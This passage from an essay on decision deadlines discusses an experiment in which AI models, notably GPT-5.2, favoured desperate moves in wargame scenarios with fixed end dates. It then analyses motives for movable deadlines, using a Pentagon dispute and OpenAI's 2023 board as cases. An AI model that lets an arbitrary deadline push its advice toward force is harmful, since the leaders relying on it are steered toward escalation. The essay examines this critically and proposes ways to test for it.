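The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a fixed end date can make desperate moves attractive to a player who has thought about them carefully, but poor evidence that hurry makes decision-makers careless. Even the first conclusion rests on few games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have landed in deadline games about 3 percent of the time, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. GPT-5.2 also showed the most dramatic contrast of the three models, so some of that contrast is probably luck.

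The scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. One scenario with a deadline concerned the survival of a regime, which might make any player more desperate with or without a time limit. Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, though he thought the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a final turn. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models with more capable ones that may behave differently.

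A leader who uses an AI adviser can run a small version of that cleaner test. An aide could describe the situation to the model twice, once with the deadline and once without, and compare the recommendations. If the model advises force only when the deadline is included, the leader should find out whether the deadline is real before following the advice. The test would take a few minutes and would be especially useful when the leader set the deadline.

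### Inferring motive from a deadline

Hegseth's deadline was movable, and the Pentagon passed up a chance to have its facts corrected. He may have set the deadline to avoid being challenged, but people also set unnecessary deadlines for other reasons, and different reasons leave different evidence.

| Motive | What one would expect to find | The Pentagon, 2026 | OpenAI's board, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
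| Avoiding challenge | Critics shut out, and the analysis written after the decision | Yes: the memo followed the order, and the negotiator wrote it | Partly: Altman got no chance to answer |
| Bargaining | A threat made to the other side, and talks that continue after the date | Yes: Michael was still negotiating on March 4 | No |
| Fear of leaks | Secrecy, and very few people told | No: the dispute was already in the newspapers | Yes |
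| Impatience | Long talks with little progress | Yes: about three months of emails | Perhaps: complaints about Altman went back years |

The Pentagon's conduct fits three of the four motives, which can coexist. Bargaining is an ordinary explanation. In experiments published in 1988, the economist Alvin Roth and two colleagues found that people negotiating under a time limit reached a large share of their agreements in the last few seconds. A negotiator who knows this has reason to set a deadline even if nothing will happen when it passes. Lin found that the Pentagon also wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticized the government. The appeals court majority saw only a dispute over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Judges with thousands of pages of evidence disagreed about why Hegseth acted, so an outsider who knows only that he could have moved the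 date should not be confident about his motive.

A movable deadline is weak evidence by itself that a leader wants to avoid challenge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 percent of leaders in such disputes want to avoid challenge, and that 60 percent of them set a movable deadline, compared with 40 percent of the rest, who do it to bargain or because they are tired of waiting. Seeing a movable deadline then raises the chance that a leader is avoiding challenge from 20 percent to only 27 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of the leaders avoiding challenge order their analysis after deciding, but only 20 percent of the others do. If the leader did that too, the chance rises to 60 percent. Whether a leader decided before gathering evidence would usually be more informative than the deadline.

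Johnson's deadline over the Gulf of Tonkin is just as hard to interpret. The absence of a deadline also proves little. OpenAI overruled its testers on GPT-4o without a deadline forcing it to, and Truman may have made up his mind early about the hydrogen bomb without one.

Each of the innocent motives for setting a deadline leaves room for some challenge, so advisers can ask to be heard without first working out the leader's motive. A leader who is bargaining has to convince the other side that the date is fixed, but can tell advisers in private that it isn't. One who fears leaks can still let a single trusted person argue the opposite case. An impatient leader can allow just one more day to consider the strongest objection. If a leader refuses all of these and can't name anything that would be lost by waiting, it becomes much more likely that the deadline is meant to avoid challenge.
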